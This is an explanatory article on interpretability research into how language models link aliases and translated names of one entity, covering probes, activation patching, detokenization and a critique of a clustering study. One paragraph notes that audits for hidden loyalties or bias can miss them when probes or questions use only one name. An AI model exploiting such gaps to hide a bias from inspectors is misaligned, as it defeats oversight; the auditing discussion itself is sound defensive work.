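# How language models represent one entity under many names and in many languages

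## Names, entities and how a model's internal states are read

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Much of what it learns concerns particular people, places, organizations and countries, most of which have more than one name. Researchers call each of these things an entity. A surface form is the exact string of characters used to name an entity, and a mention is one occurrence of a name in a text. Researchers want to know whether a model ties an entity's surface forms to a single internal representation or learns about each name more or less separately.

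The United States is a convenient example because it has so many names. English speakers write "the United States", "the U.S.", "USA", "America", "the States" and, jokingly, "Murica". A United Nations (2023) list of country names gives the formal name in six languages, including "États-Unis d'Amérique", "Estados Unidos de América", "Соединенные Штаты Америки" and "美利坚合众国". Everyday Chinese shortens the last of these to "美国". Vietnam's official name for the country, "Hoa Kỳ", means "flower flag" and comes from what people in Canton called the American flag after a merchant ship brought it there in 1784. These names illustrate the questions and are not findings, since most experiments on language models used other names, from landmarks to basketball teams.

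One name can also refer to several entities. "Washington" may mean a city, a state, the first US president or the federal government. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) call this "mention ambiguity", and they call the use of several names for one entity "mention variability". Nearly identical names can also refer to different things in different languages. English "America" nearly always means the country, while Spanish "América" normally means the two continents. To handle names well, a model therefore has to treat "USA" and "America" as the same entity while distinguishing George Washington from the city.

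### Alias, translation, transliteration and metonymy

An alias is another surface form for the same entity, such as a nickname, a birth name or an abbreviation. "USA" and "America" are aliases in English. In its *Glossary of Terms for the Standardization of Geographical Names*, the United Nations Group of Experts on Geographical Names (2002) calls different names for one place "allonyms", such as "Hull" and "Kingston upon Hull". The glossary also uses the term for names in different languages, such as "Swansea" and its Welsh name "Abertawe".

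Translation carries over the meaning of a name. "États-Unis" combines the French words for "states" and "united". Translators often translate only the general part of a name, as when "Lago di Como" becomes "Lake Como".

Transliteration converts a name's written characters into another script. "Владивосток" becomes "Vladivostok" more or less letter by letter, ideally in a way that lets a reader recover the Russian. Transcription, which is also loosely called transliteration, carries over the sound and usually can't be reversed cleanly. For example, "Щукино" becomes "Shchukino" in English, and a computer converting that back might produce "Шчукино". Many real names mix methods. In "美利坚合众国", the first three characters imitate the sound of "American" and the last three translate "united states", while "美国" keeps one character from the sound and adds the word for "country". This mixture matters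 for a model because the clues differ from pair to pair. "America" shares most of its letters with "América" but none with "美国", so a model can connect the second pair only through how people use the two names.

An alias, a proper translation and a transliteration all keep the same referent. Metonymy, which uses the name of one thing for another closely connected with it, may change it. In "Washington rejected the treaty", "Washington" means the U.S. government, so the sentence reports the same event as "the United States rejected the treaty", and a model should treat the two alike. The country's name is arguably a metonym here too, since officials did the rejecting. In "Washington flooded last night", "Washington" means the city, and replacing it with "the United States" would make the sentence false. Whether "Washington" and "the United States" should share a representation therefore depends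 on the sentence, while "USA" and "the U.S." should always share one.

### What a model computes when it reads a name

A model first splits text into tokens, which are often parts of words. Every model has its own way of splitting text, and the tokens don't always correspond to meaningful units. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets laypeople look inside language models.

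The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, though some researchers call it an activation. In Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, it contains 4,096 numbers. Each layer also adds information to a token's state from the states of earlier tokens, but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to choose the next token.

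Because of this one-way flow, the model's hidden state at "United" cannot reflect "States", which is one reason researchers usually read a name's hidden state at its last token. In "Washington rejected the treaty", the hidden state at "Washington" still cannot reflect the verb that points to a government, because the verb comes later. Sakata and colleagues addressed this by giving the model every sentence twice and reading the name in the second copy.

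A feature is a direction in a model's hidden states that responds to one recognizable kind of content. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a total that measures how strongly the feature is present. A set of weights that gave a high total whenever a text concerned the United States, and a low one otherwise, would define a feature for the country. Such a feature may not exist, and if it does, it may respond to "America" but not to "美国".

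### The tools and their limits

The simplest comparison between two names measures the angle between their hidden states. For states *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where the top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The trouble lies in what counts as high. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, review evidence that hidden states can crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens score high, and that a few outlying numbers in the list can dominate the result. A similarity of 0.9 between "USA" and "America" means little until one knows the figure for "USA" and "Canada".

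A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's hidden states, such as whether a text concerns the United States or some other country. High accuracy on new examples shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of what model states contain, and urges caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. Probes also need controls. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models handle cause and effect, kept each question and its reversed version together in either the training or the test data, and used a second probe on shuffled labels to see how much accuracy came from the probe itself. Work on names needs a similar precaution,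 because if a probe has seen "America" in training, its accuracy on "America" can't show whether knowledge transfers to that name.

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break hidden states into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then inspect what each feature responds to, and may find one for a country that nobody specified in advance. But the features partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the model. Barez and colleagues list several known failures, including splitting (one concept is spread over several narrower features), absorption (a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does), duplicates, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. If one feature responds to "USA" and another to "America", the split may come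 from the model or from the autoencoder. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also cites evaluations in which autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing.

The logit lens treats a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's and converts it into vocabulary scores with the model's own final step. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens at layer 20 to the state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. The method is quick and its output is readable, but later layers can overwrite what it shows, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. It also shows only single tokens, so at best it shows a fragment of a name that spans several tokens. A variant called the tuned lens adds a learned translator for each layer. *Capsule Lens* (2026) explains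 that this corrects for the mismatch between the format of middle layers and that of the last.

Activation patching is the one tool here that intervenes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and overwrite one chosen state with the saved one.
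3. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".
4. Repeat for the other layers or components of interest.

If the answer changes, the copied state carried information about the landmark that the model uses. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, only the language differs and the landmark stays the same, so patching finds where the model keeps track of language. Copying a state from a prompt that produces the right answer into one that does not tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, partly because some models have backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. Any result holds for the prompts used and may not hold for others.

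### Four tests of sameness

With these tools, "the model treats two names as one entity" can mean at least four things.

1. The hidden states of the two names lie close together, closer than those of names for similar but different entities.
2. A probe trained on one name works on the other: it learns to recognize the country from "the United States" and still recognizes it in sentences that say "America" or "美国".
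3. Swapping one name's state for the other's leaves the output unchanged.
4. The model gives the same answers whichever name the question uses.

Two names can pass any one of these tests and fail the next, so the tests don't form a scale from weak to strong. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a probe that checks whether the second number is positive would give opposite results for them. Conversely, with three numbers, (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) have a similarity of only about 0.01, but a probe that reads only the first number gives the same result for both. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so there are many ways for both situations to arise.

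How close two states are does not reliably predict the result of the swap test either. Scott and colleagues followed words with two meanings, such as "bank", through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The states for the two meanings grew most distinct in the middle layers, then became partly similar again in the late layers, where the predictions differed most. Patching showed that those late states still determined the output. The study tested one word with two meanings rather than two names for one entity, but the same caution about cosine similarity applies.

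A probe can transfer perfectly between two names for an entity even when swapping their hidden states changes the model's output, because a hidden state contains more than the entity's identity. For example, copying the state for "美国" (United States) into an English sentence may make the model start writing in Chinese while still having the right country, so it matters which part of the output changed. If nothing changes after a swap, the two states may be interchangeable, or the model may have already passed the information on to other tokens and stopped using that state. A sensible control is to copy in the state for "Canada" at the same place. If the answer still doesn't change, the first swap is not evidence that the two states are interchangeable.

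A model's answers need to be checked separately, because a swap at one layer in one prompt reveals little about how the model will answer a different question or write a reply of several paragraphs. A model may also fail to express information it holds. *Causal Tongue-Tie* compared a probe with the model's yes-or-no reply from the same run and found that a model can encode which of two things causes the other without showing it in its reply. At least one failure has been reported for the running example. Sakata and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing "The U.S." with "America" in a prompt about the capital changed the word the model predicted. Matching answers do not establish a shared representation either, because a model could have learned the capital of "America" and the capital of "the USA" as two separate facts.

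Complete merging is not ideal. Sakata and colleagues point out that a model that sent every mention of an entity to exactly the same state would get a perfect score for grouping names, but related work on classifiers suggests that such collapse can make a network generalize worse. A model that could not tell "Murica" from "the United States of America" would also be poor at continuing a joke that used the first name or a treaty that used the second.

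This matters when inspecting a model's internals for favoritism toward a particular person or state, including hidden loyalties. An inspector who trains a probe on "the United States" and finds nothing suspicious in Chinese text has learned very little unless the probe also works on "美国". A feature for "Washington" may respond to weather reports as readily as to diplomacy and cause false alarms. An inspector who relies on the model's answers instead, and uses the official name in every question, will miss a bias that appears only under a nickname.

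## How a model assembles an entity from the pieces of its name

Most names reach a model as several tokens, so the model has to combine each name's tokens before it can treat two names alike. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which GPT-J, an open model from 2021, receives the name of Seattle's observation tower as "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". Each token starts as a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs, so the numbers for "le" don't indicate a tower or Seattle. Researchers use the term "detokenization" for combining such tokens into a representation of the whole word or name.

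Every layer makes two additions to a token's hidden state:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward step, also called an MLP, then transforms each token's state without reference to any other token. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the usual account goes like this:

1. In the first few layers, attention carries information about "Space" and "Need" to "le".
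2. Feed-forward steps combine it with what is already at "le", whose state comes to represent the whole name.
3. Further feed-forward steps add what the model learned about the tower in training, such as its city.
4. In later layers, attention carries the city from "le" to "downtown", and the model predicts "Seattle".

The assembly happens at the last token because only that token can draw on all the others. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out that the "Space" in "Space Needle" could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station". It would therefore be too early to add facts about Seattle at "Space". Some names can be identified before their last token. After "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower.

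### Joining the pieces

Part of the first step can be seen in a model's weights without running the model on any text. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) worked out which earlier tokens the first layer of GPT-2 favors for any given token. The layer has twelve attention heads, each with its own weights. For "Jackson", one head gives its highest scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", and for "tarian", another favors "Liber". When one candidate token forms a word or phrase with the current token and another doesn't, the best head scores the first candidate higher 88% of the time. Four of the twelve heads do worse than chance. Other terms in the attention formula favor nearby tokens, whatever they are. Combined with the token scores, these terms direct attention from "Jackson" to a "Michael" just before it, which the model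 needs to distinguish Michael Jackson from Peter Jackson. The analysis covers only the first layer of GPT-2, an old model, and can't show what later layers do with the result.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the first two steps by taking English words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole and forcing each into two tokens, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". If, near the end of the network, the state at "or" was close to the state for the whole word, the model had reassembled it. The cosine similarity between the two states was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", which was split into "err" and "or".

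These two inputs differ only in their first piece, so any difference between the runs at "or" must come through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0), and the state moved toward "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap to a successful run. For pairs that share their first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore delivers information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last one. The attention effect is much weaker in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", at 6% compared with 51% for split words on a comparable measure.

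Longer words take more layers to assemble because the middle pieces relay information from the first piece to the last. Two-token words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-token words by layer 6. Both stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

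These results don't settle how models handle proper names. The method compares a split word with its single-token version. Names that always span several tokens have no such version, so Busigin and Pinter excluded them and call the question open. A forced split is also an unusual input, because Llama-2-7B normally receives "poor" as one token. GPT-J, by contrast, received "Need" and "le" together whenever its training text mentioned the tower.

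In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) also studied words that naturally span several tokens. They took the hidden state at a word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked Llama-2-7B to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked, so the model often, but not always, combines a word's tokens into a single state.

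Their most relevant experiment used country names, although these were again single tokens that the researchers had split in two. Given "The capital of [country] is", the model answered correctly 95% of the time with whole names and 88% with split ones. Removing some feed-forward updates at random lowered this to 74%. Removing the same number of updates that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%, so the model was using the reassembled name to find the capital.

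The two studies disagree about what the feed-forward step does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieval from an "inner lexicon" of words. Busigin and Pinter scaled the step's output up and down and found that the reconstruction improved and worsened smoothly, with no threshold. They concluded that the model composes words rather than looking them up. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and allow it to mix several stored vectors.

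### What collects at the last token

Earlier evidence that facts gather at the end of a name comes from real names. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran prompts such as the one about the Space Needle through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. They added random noise to the name's starting vectors, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored one clean hidden state at a time. Restoring the state at the name's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for 1.6.

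In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) then examined what the state contains. They applied the logit lens at each layer and measured what share of the 50 top-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity, leaving out common words. For the average of the name's starting vectors, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. At the name's last token, it rose to nearly 50% in the later layers of both models. They call this build-up "subject enrichment". Canceling ten consecutive early feed-forward steps at the last token in GPT-2 XL reduced the share by about 88%, while canceling attention steps reduced it by less than 30%.

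The measure can count words that occur in passages about an entity but aren't facts about it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The enriched state seems to hold many associations, from which later attention steps select the one relevant to the prompt.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* GPT and Llama models fit the earlier account, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model, early attention at the name's last token contributed more than the feed-forward steps. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen, so the two may count as a single exception. One of their three tests also failed to show the difference, which they attribute to that test suppressing attention only weakly. Hase and colleagues found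 that, across 652 facts in GPT-J, the layers where restoring a state brought back the answer did not predict the layers where an edit would succeed in changing what the model associates with an entity.

As facts accumulate at the last token, the pieces of the name become harder to read there. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify a token, or one of its neighbors, from the token's hidden state. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for both "Star" and "Wars". It did not drop this way at other tokens. They call this "token erasure" and found it in 5,063 factual prompts for Llama-2-7B, in names from Wikipedia and in ordinary multi-token words. The model probably replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole, which would have to happen for two names to share a representation. But a failed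 probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, and the study covered only English and entities the models already handled correctly. Erasure also detects names poorly. When Feucht and colleagues used it to pick words and names out of Wikipedia text, 45% of the sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7B were real words or names, compared with only 5% from Llama-3-8B, and they missed the great majority of the real ones with both models.

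A model can often rebuild a name that a simple probe can no longer spell out. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) gave models only the hidden state from a name's last token and a vector trained to make them write the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, but at most 9% of random three-token sequences. A name's frequency in text like the training data mattered more than its length in tokens. A well-known long name may therefore form a better unit than an obscure short one, and a rare nickname may never form one.

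### Different pieces, one entity

"USA", "United States of America" and "美国" start out as different token sequences, usually of different lengths. The starting vectors for "United", "States" and "of" are also used in many other names, so the model must compute whatever the full name shares with the other two, mostly in the early layers. This fits the results of Sakata and colleagues, whose scores for grouping names by entity were low before the first layer and rose quickly after it. If a tokenizer keeps both "USA" and "美国" whole, though, training may have given them similar vectors from the start.

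The early layers also have to distinguish names that end in the same token. "United States of America", "Bank of America" and "Captain America" often do, so their final tokens start with the same vector, and the model can tell them apart only by attending to the earlier tokens. Even a small change in spelling can change how many tokens the model has to combine. According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

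Tokenizers also differ in which names they keep whole. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names against twelve tokenizers. Of these, 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, but only 4,052 were in all twelve. "Emily" may be one token where "Emilee" is two. Nayeem and Rafiei then matched 200 whole names with 200 split ones for frequency, length and demographic associations, and placed them in prompts about topics such as hiring and lending. In the middle layers of three models, the two groups led to systematically different predictions of adjectives. The way a name is split may therefore still affect how a model represents it after combining the pieces. However, the study compared different names rather than aliases for one entity, and it can't rule out that the models had seen one group more often in training.

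Differences in length also complicate comparisons at a fixed layer. If six-token names behave like six-token words, a model may have finished assembling a short name by layer 2 but not a long one. Low similarity between the two at that layer could reflect this delay rather than two separate representations of the country.

### Where to read a name

A researcher who wants one hidden state per name has to choose which token to take it from, and the choice can change the result. Enrichment is another reason to prefer the last token, since Geva and colleagues found far fewer related words at a name's first token, at the token after the name and at the end of the prompt than at the name's last token. But the last token does not always hold the full name. When Morand and colleagues also gave Phi-2 the original text, so that it could copy the name, its exact matches rose from 64% to 93%.

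Averaging the states of all the name's tokens keeps more of the spelling than using the last token's state. With starting vectors alone, averaging raised exact matches in Phi-2 from 33% to 51%, though the order of the pieces could get lost, and "ITALY" came out as "YALIT". But averaging lost some of the meaning. When Morand and colleagues trained a linear map from landmarks to their countries, averaged states worked worse than last-token states. Averaging can also reward shared spelling when comparing aliases. Sakata and colleagues got nearly the same overall results with both methods, except that before the first layer of Llama-2-7B, averaging gave higher scores for matching different names, probably because names for one entity often share pieces. At that stage, averaging would make "United States" and "United States of America" look alike, but would help much less with "USA".

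Reading at a later token lets the state include information from the words after the name, which matters for an ambiguous name like "Washington". But the model also uses that state for other computations. In tests for *NER Retriever* (2025), a system that searches text for entities of a requested type, states from the end of the sentence gave a retrieval score of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for states from the last token of the name. Later states can also hold information about more than one entity. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that probes could read a trait of the current entity from a token's state and, less accurately, a trait of the previous entity. If a probe for the United States responds at "Canada" in "The United States sued Canada", it may be detecting information that remains from the earlier name.

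Repeating the sentence, as Sakata and colleagues did, avoids much of this, because the state still comes from the name. The decoded name also depends on the layer. Morand and colleagues decoded Phi-2's state at "Lights" in "The City of Lights iconic landmark" and got "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11, "City of Lights" again at layer 21 and "Paris" at layer 26. Someone who read only layer 21 might conclude that the model did not connect the nickname to the city.

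## Whether different names for one entity form one cluster

Sakata and colleagues tested on several thousand entities whether a model's hidden states for one entity's names are closer to each other than to its states for other entities. They found that the states for an entity's names mostly cluster together, especially in the early layers, but less so when the names have little spelling in common. Their method helped the models somewhat, so the scores need careful interpretation.

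### From sentences to clusters

The five models were GPT-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The sentences, all in English, came from ZELDA, a dataset whose labels link each name in a text to the entity it refers to. Sakata and colleagues dropped entities with fewer than five mentions and sentences of more than 500 tokens. That left 164,516 sentences about 7,877 entities, or about 21 per entity.

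The researchers took each name's last-token state from the second copy of a repeated sentence and compressed it to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA finds the directions that best separate labeled groups, here the entities, while keeping each group compact. Scores rose only slowly beyond 20 directions. Llama-2-7B's overall score was 0.51 with five, 0.91 with 20 and 0.96 with 200.

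The scoring went as follows:

1. Average the states of all of an entity's mentions. The result is the entity's centroid.
2. Assign every mention to the nearest centroid, whichever entity the mention refers to. The mentions at one centroid form a cluster.
3. Compare the clusters with the true entities.

The comparison uses two numbers. Purity is high when each cluster contains mostly one entity, and inverse purity is high when each entity's mentions end up in its own cluster. With *N* mentions in total, *C*ₑ for the cluster around the centroid of entity *e*, and *M*ₑ for the mentions of *e*,

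purity = (1/*N*) Σₑ max_f |*C*ₑ ∩ *M*_f|

inverse purity = (1/*N*) Σₑ |*C*ₑ ∩ *M*ₑ|

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Purity counts the mentions of each cluster's most common entity, while inverse purity counts only the mentions assigned to their own entity's centroid. F1 is high only when both purity and inverse purity are high.

For a small example, suppose that a hidden state were a single number and that a model produced these ten:

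| Mentions | State | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| four of "USA" | 0 | United States |
| three of "America" | 10 | Canada |
| one of "Canada" | 0 | United States |
| two of "Canada" | 10 | Canada |

The centroid for the United States is 30/7, or about 4.3, and Canada's is 20/3, or about 6.7. The first cluster holds four mentions of the United States and one of Canada. The second holds three of the United States and two of Canada. Purity is (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7, inverse purity is (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6, and F1 is about 0.65.

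The two numbers differ here only because Canada's cluster contains more mentions of the United States than of Canada. When every entity is the most common one in its own cluster, both numbers equal the share of mentions nearest their own centroid, so an F1 of 0.9 means that this share is roughly 90%.

A model can score high even if it misplaces one of an entity's names. If a set of texts used "United States" 95 times and "the States" five times, the centroid would be close to the representations of "United States". A model could misplace every "the States" and still get about 95% of the country's mentions right. The score also depends on which other entities are in the data. Sakata and colleagues note that a model might confuse Barack Obama with Michelle Obama, but that the score can't show this if either of them is missing.

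### How ambiguous and how varied a name is

Because easy cases can dominate an overall score, the researchers also sorted the data by difficulty. They measured how ambiguous a name is by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the name's mentions that refer to entity *i*. In their data, "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and to the river 12 times, which gives 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency six times each, which gives 1.20. A name that always refers to the same thing scores 0, and the study left such names out of this part. The remaining subset had 602 names and 1,386 entities.

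Variability measures how differently an entity's names are spelled. It starts from the edit distance between two names, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer name puts the result between 0 and 1, and averaging over all pairs of names gives the entity's score. For three names of the United States:

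- "US" and "USA" differ by one insertion, and the longer name has three characters, so the distance is 1/3.
- "US" and "America" have no characters in common. Turning one into the other takes seven changes, and the longer name has seven characters, so the distance is 1.
- "USA" and "America" share a capital "A", but at opposite ends, so this pair also takes seven changes and the distance is 1.

The average is 7/9, or about 0.78. The measure does not account for how names are formed. "USA" and "United States of America" have a distance of 21/24, or about 0.88, although the first is the initials of the second. A high score can therefore come from either an obvious abbreviation or two names that a model can connect only if it has learned that they refer to the same entity.

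### What the models did

For each layer, Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against difficulty and took the area under the curve, which works roughly like an average over easy and hard cases. The best layer of each model gave these results:

| | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
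| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| One random vector per name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| One random vector per mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The last three rows are baselines that ignore the sentence. FastText is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector based on the texts it appears in. Random vectors contain no information about the entities, but they still score 0.67 on ambiguous names because every mention gets a different vector, so mentions of different people called "Obama" can look separate by coincidence. The baseline for the models' scores on ambiguous names is therefore 0.67 rather than zero.

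GPT-2 barely beats FastText on varied names, and the two tie at 0.85 on the overall score in 20 dimensions. Much of the grouping can evidently be done without processing the sentence, because an entity's names either share words, such as "Emmy" and "Emmy Awards", or tend to appear in similar texts. The larger models do better, especially where names are ambiguous.

Sakata and colleagues plotted Llama-2-7B's states for "Georgia" in sentences about the country and about the U.S. state. The two sets of states were mixed before the first layer and formed separate groups by layer 8. The surrounding words must account for the change. A two-dimensional plot can exaggerate gaps, but the model's score across all ambiguous names also rose, from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8.

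For varied names, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 0.29 to 0.82 over the same layers, then fell steadily to 0.64 at the last one. The scores of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B fell by similar amounts. But on ambiguous names, Llama-2-7B's last layer scored 0.88, as high as any layer. So the late layers still distinguished entities that share a name, such as the two Georgias, while grouping an entity's various names less well. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing to predict the next word interferes with the grouping. That seems plausible, since the words likely to follow a name depend partly on which name the writer chose. Comparing names only at the last layer would therefore underestimate how similarly the model represents them.

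All five models did markedly worse when variability exceeded 0.8. The paper's example is the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés", and Llama-2-7B's F1 in such cases was about 0.5. A model could get a score like that by grouping one name correctly and missing the other, but the paper doesn't report which mentions were grouped wrongly. The three names for the United States have a variability of 0.78, just below this range. Predicting a score for the country from that figure would be risky, because its names are far more common than "Taugrés" and the study didn't separate the effect of unusual spelling from that of rarity.

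Two further experiments tested whether the clusters affect what a model does. In the first, the researchers copied a name's state into the position of "X" in a question for Llama-2-13B: "Does X refer to A or B?" One option was the right entity and the other was its nearest neighbor, such as San Diego and San Francisco. With states from the early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But it was only slightly more accurate for entities with better-separated states (a correlation of about 0.18). Many of the copied states presumably came from a name spelled the same as the correct option, so the model could have matched the spelling instead of the entity.

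Llama-2-7B's answers about an organization agreed 71% of the time when its names looked similar and 39% of the time when they looked different. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a correct answer can become incorrect when the name changes.

### How much the dimension reduction helps

LDA uses the entity labels to choose its 20 directions, favoring those in which "USA" and "America" coincide and discarding those in which they differ. A high score therefore shows that a 20-number summary of the states groups names by entity, but the full states may still be far apart. They keep information about the particular name, since Morand and colleagues could often regenerate a name exactly from its state.

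The failures give some evidence of both kinds of information. Phi-2 wrote "Yangon" from the state for "Rangoon". Yangon is the same city's current name, yet the exact-match measure counted it as an error, just as it would count "New York City" as a wrong answer for "NYC". But the same sample of errors includes "Changsha" for "Wenchang", a different Chinese city, so a single "Yangon" is only weak evidence that the state identified the city.

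The larger worry is that Sakata and colleagues describe no separate test data for LDA or the clustering score. The same mentions apparently determined the 20 directions, defined the centroids and produced the score. Methods that use group labels can create separation where none exists. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, a review of methods for comparing anatomical shapes, illustrates this with measurements of 100 females split at random into two groups. The groups overlapped completely in an ordinary plot but separated slightly in one that used the group labels.

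To check for noise, the study scored random vectors. They scored 0.99 in 4,096 dimensions, because each mention contributes to its own entity's centroid and so pulls that centroid toward itself. In 20 dimensions they scored only 0.01, which is why the researchers avoided the full states. However, they generated the 20-dimensional vectors directly instead of compressing longer ones with LDA, so the result doesn't show what LDA can extract from noise. A better control would shuffle the entity labels, refit LDA and recompute the score.

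That score would probably be low. *Sparse linear discriminant analysis by thresholding for high dimensional data* (2011) notes that LDA works well when there are far fewer variables than training examples, and here there are about 40 sentences for each of the 4,096 numbers. A rough calculation for random data of this size suggests that, even in LDA's best direction, only about 14% of the variation would lie between entities, compared with 5% in a random direction. That is far too little to tell 7,877 entities apart. LDA alone also can't explain why the score for varied names rose from 0.29 to 0.82 between layers of Llama-2-7B, because the researchers applied the same procedure to every layer. Comparisons between models are less reliable, since LDA had 4,096 numbers to choose from in Llama-2-7B but only 768 in GPT-2 and 300 in FastText.

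A harder problem is that LDA was fitted with labels marking "Taugrés" and "Saski Baskonia" as the same team, so the score doesn't show whether its directions would also group two names that weren't paired during fitting. The researchers did train a linear probe on 80% of the data and test it on the rest, with an F1 of about 0.9. But they describe a split by sentence, not by name, so "Taugrés" could appear in both parts, and the probe also used the LDA-compressed states. Fitting LDA on half of the entities and scoring the other half would settle the question, as would leaving out one alias of each entity during fitting. Still, LDA used only 20 directions for thousands of entities, which leaves little room to learn each pair of aliases separately. The states must contain some general grouping by entity for this to work as well as it does, but how well that grouping extends to a new name is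 unknown.

### Whether the sentence gives the entity away

Two names may also have similar states because the sentences around them are similar. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), a study of whether models can identify people in anonymized texts, includes a Wikipedia passage about Abraham Lincoln with his name masked. The passage still describes the 16th president of the United States, who "was assassinated in 1865". Almost any word put in place of the name could get a Lincoln-like state. Repeating each sentence makes this more likely, because the words after the name can then affect its state too.

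Bruera and Herbelot (2021), in *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers*, measured how well context alone identifies an entity. They split 59 novels in half and masked the characters' names, so two older language models, ELMo and BERT, had to build each character's vector from the surrounding words. They then took a character's average vector from one half and ranked all the vectors from the other half by their similarity to it. For common nouns, the right match most often came first. For characters it did so less often, perhaps partly because people in the same story do many of the same things. The entities in Sakata and colleagues' data range from rugby teams to television awards, so their contexts are probably easier to tell apart than those of two characters in one novel.

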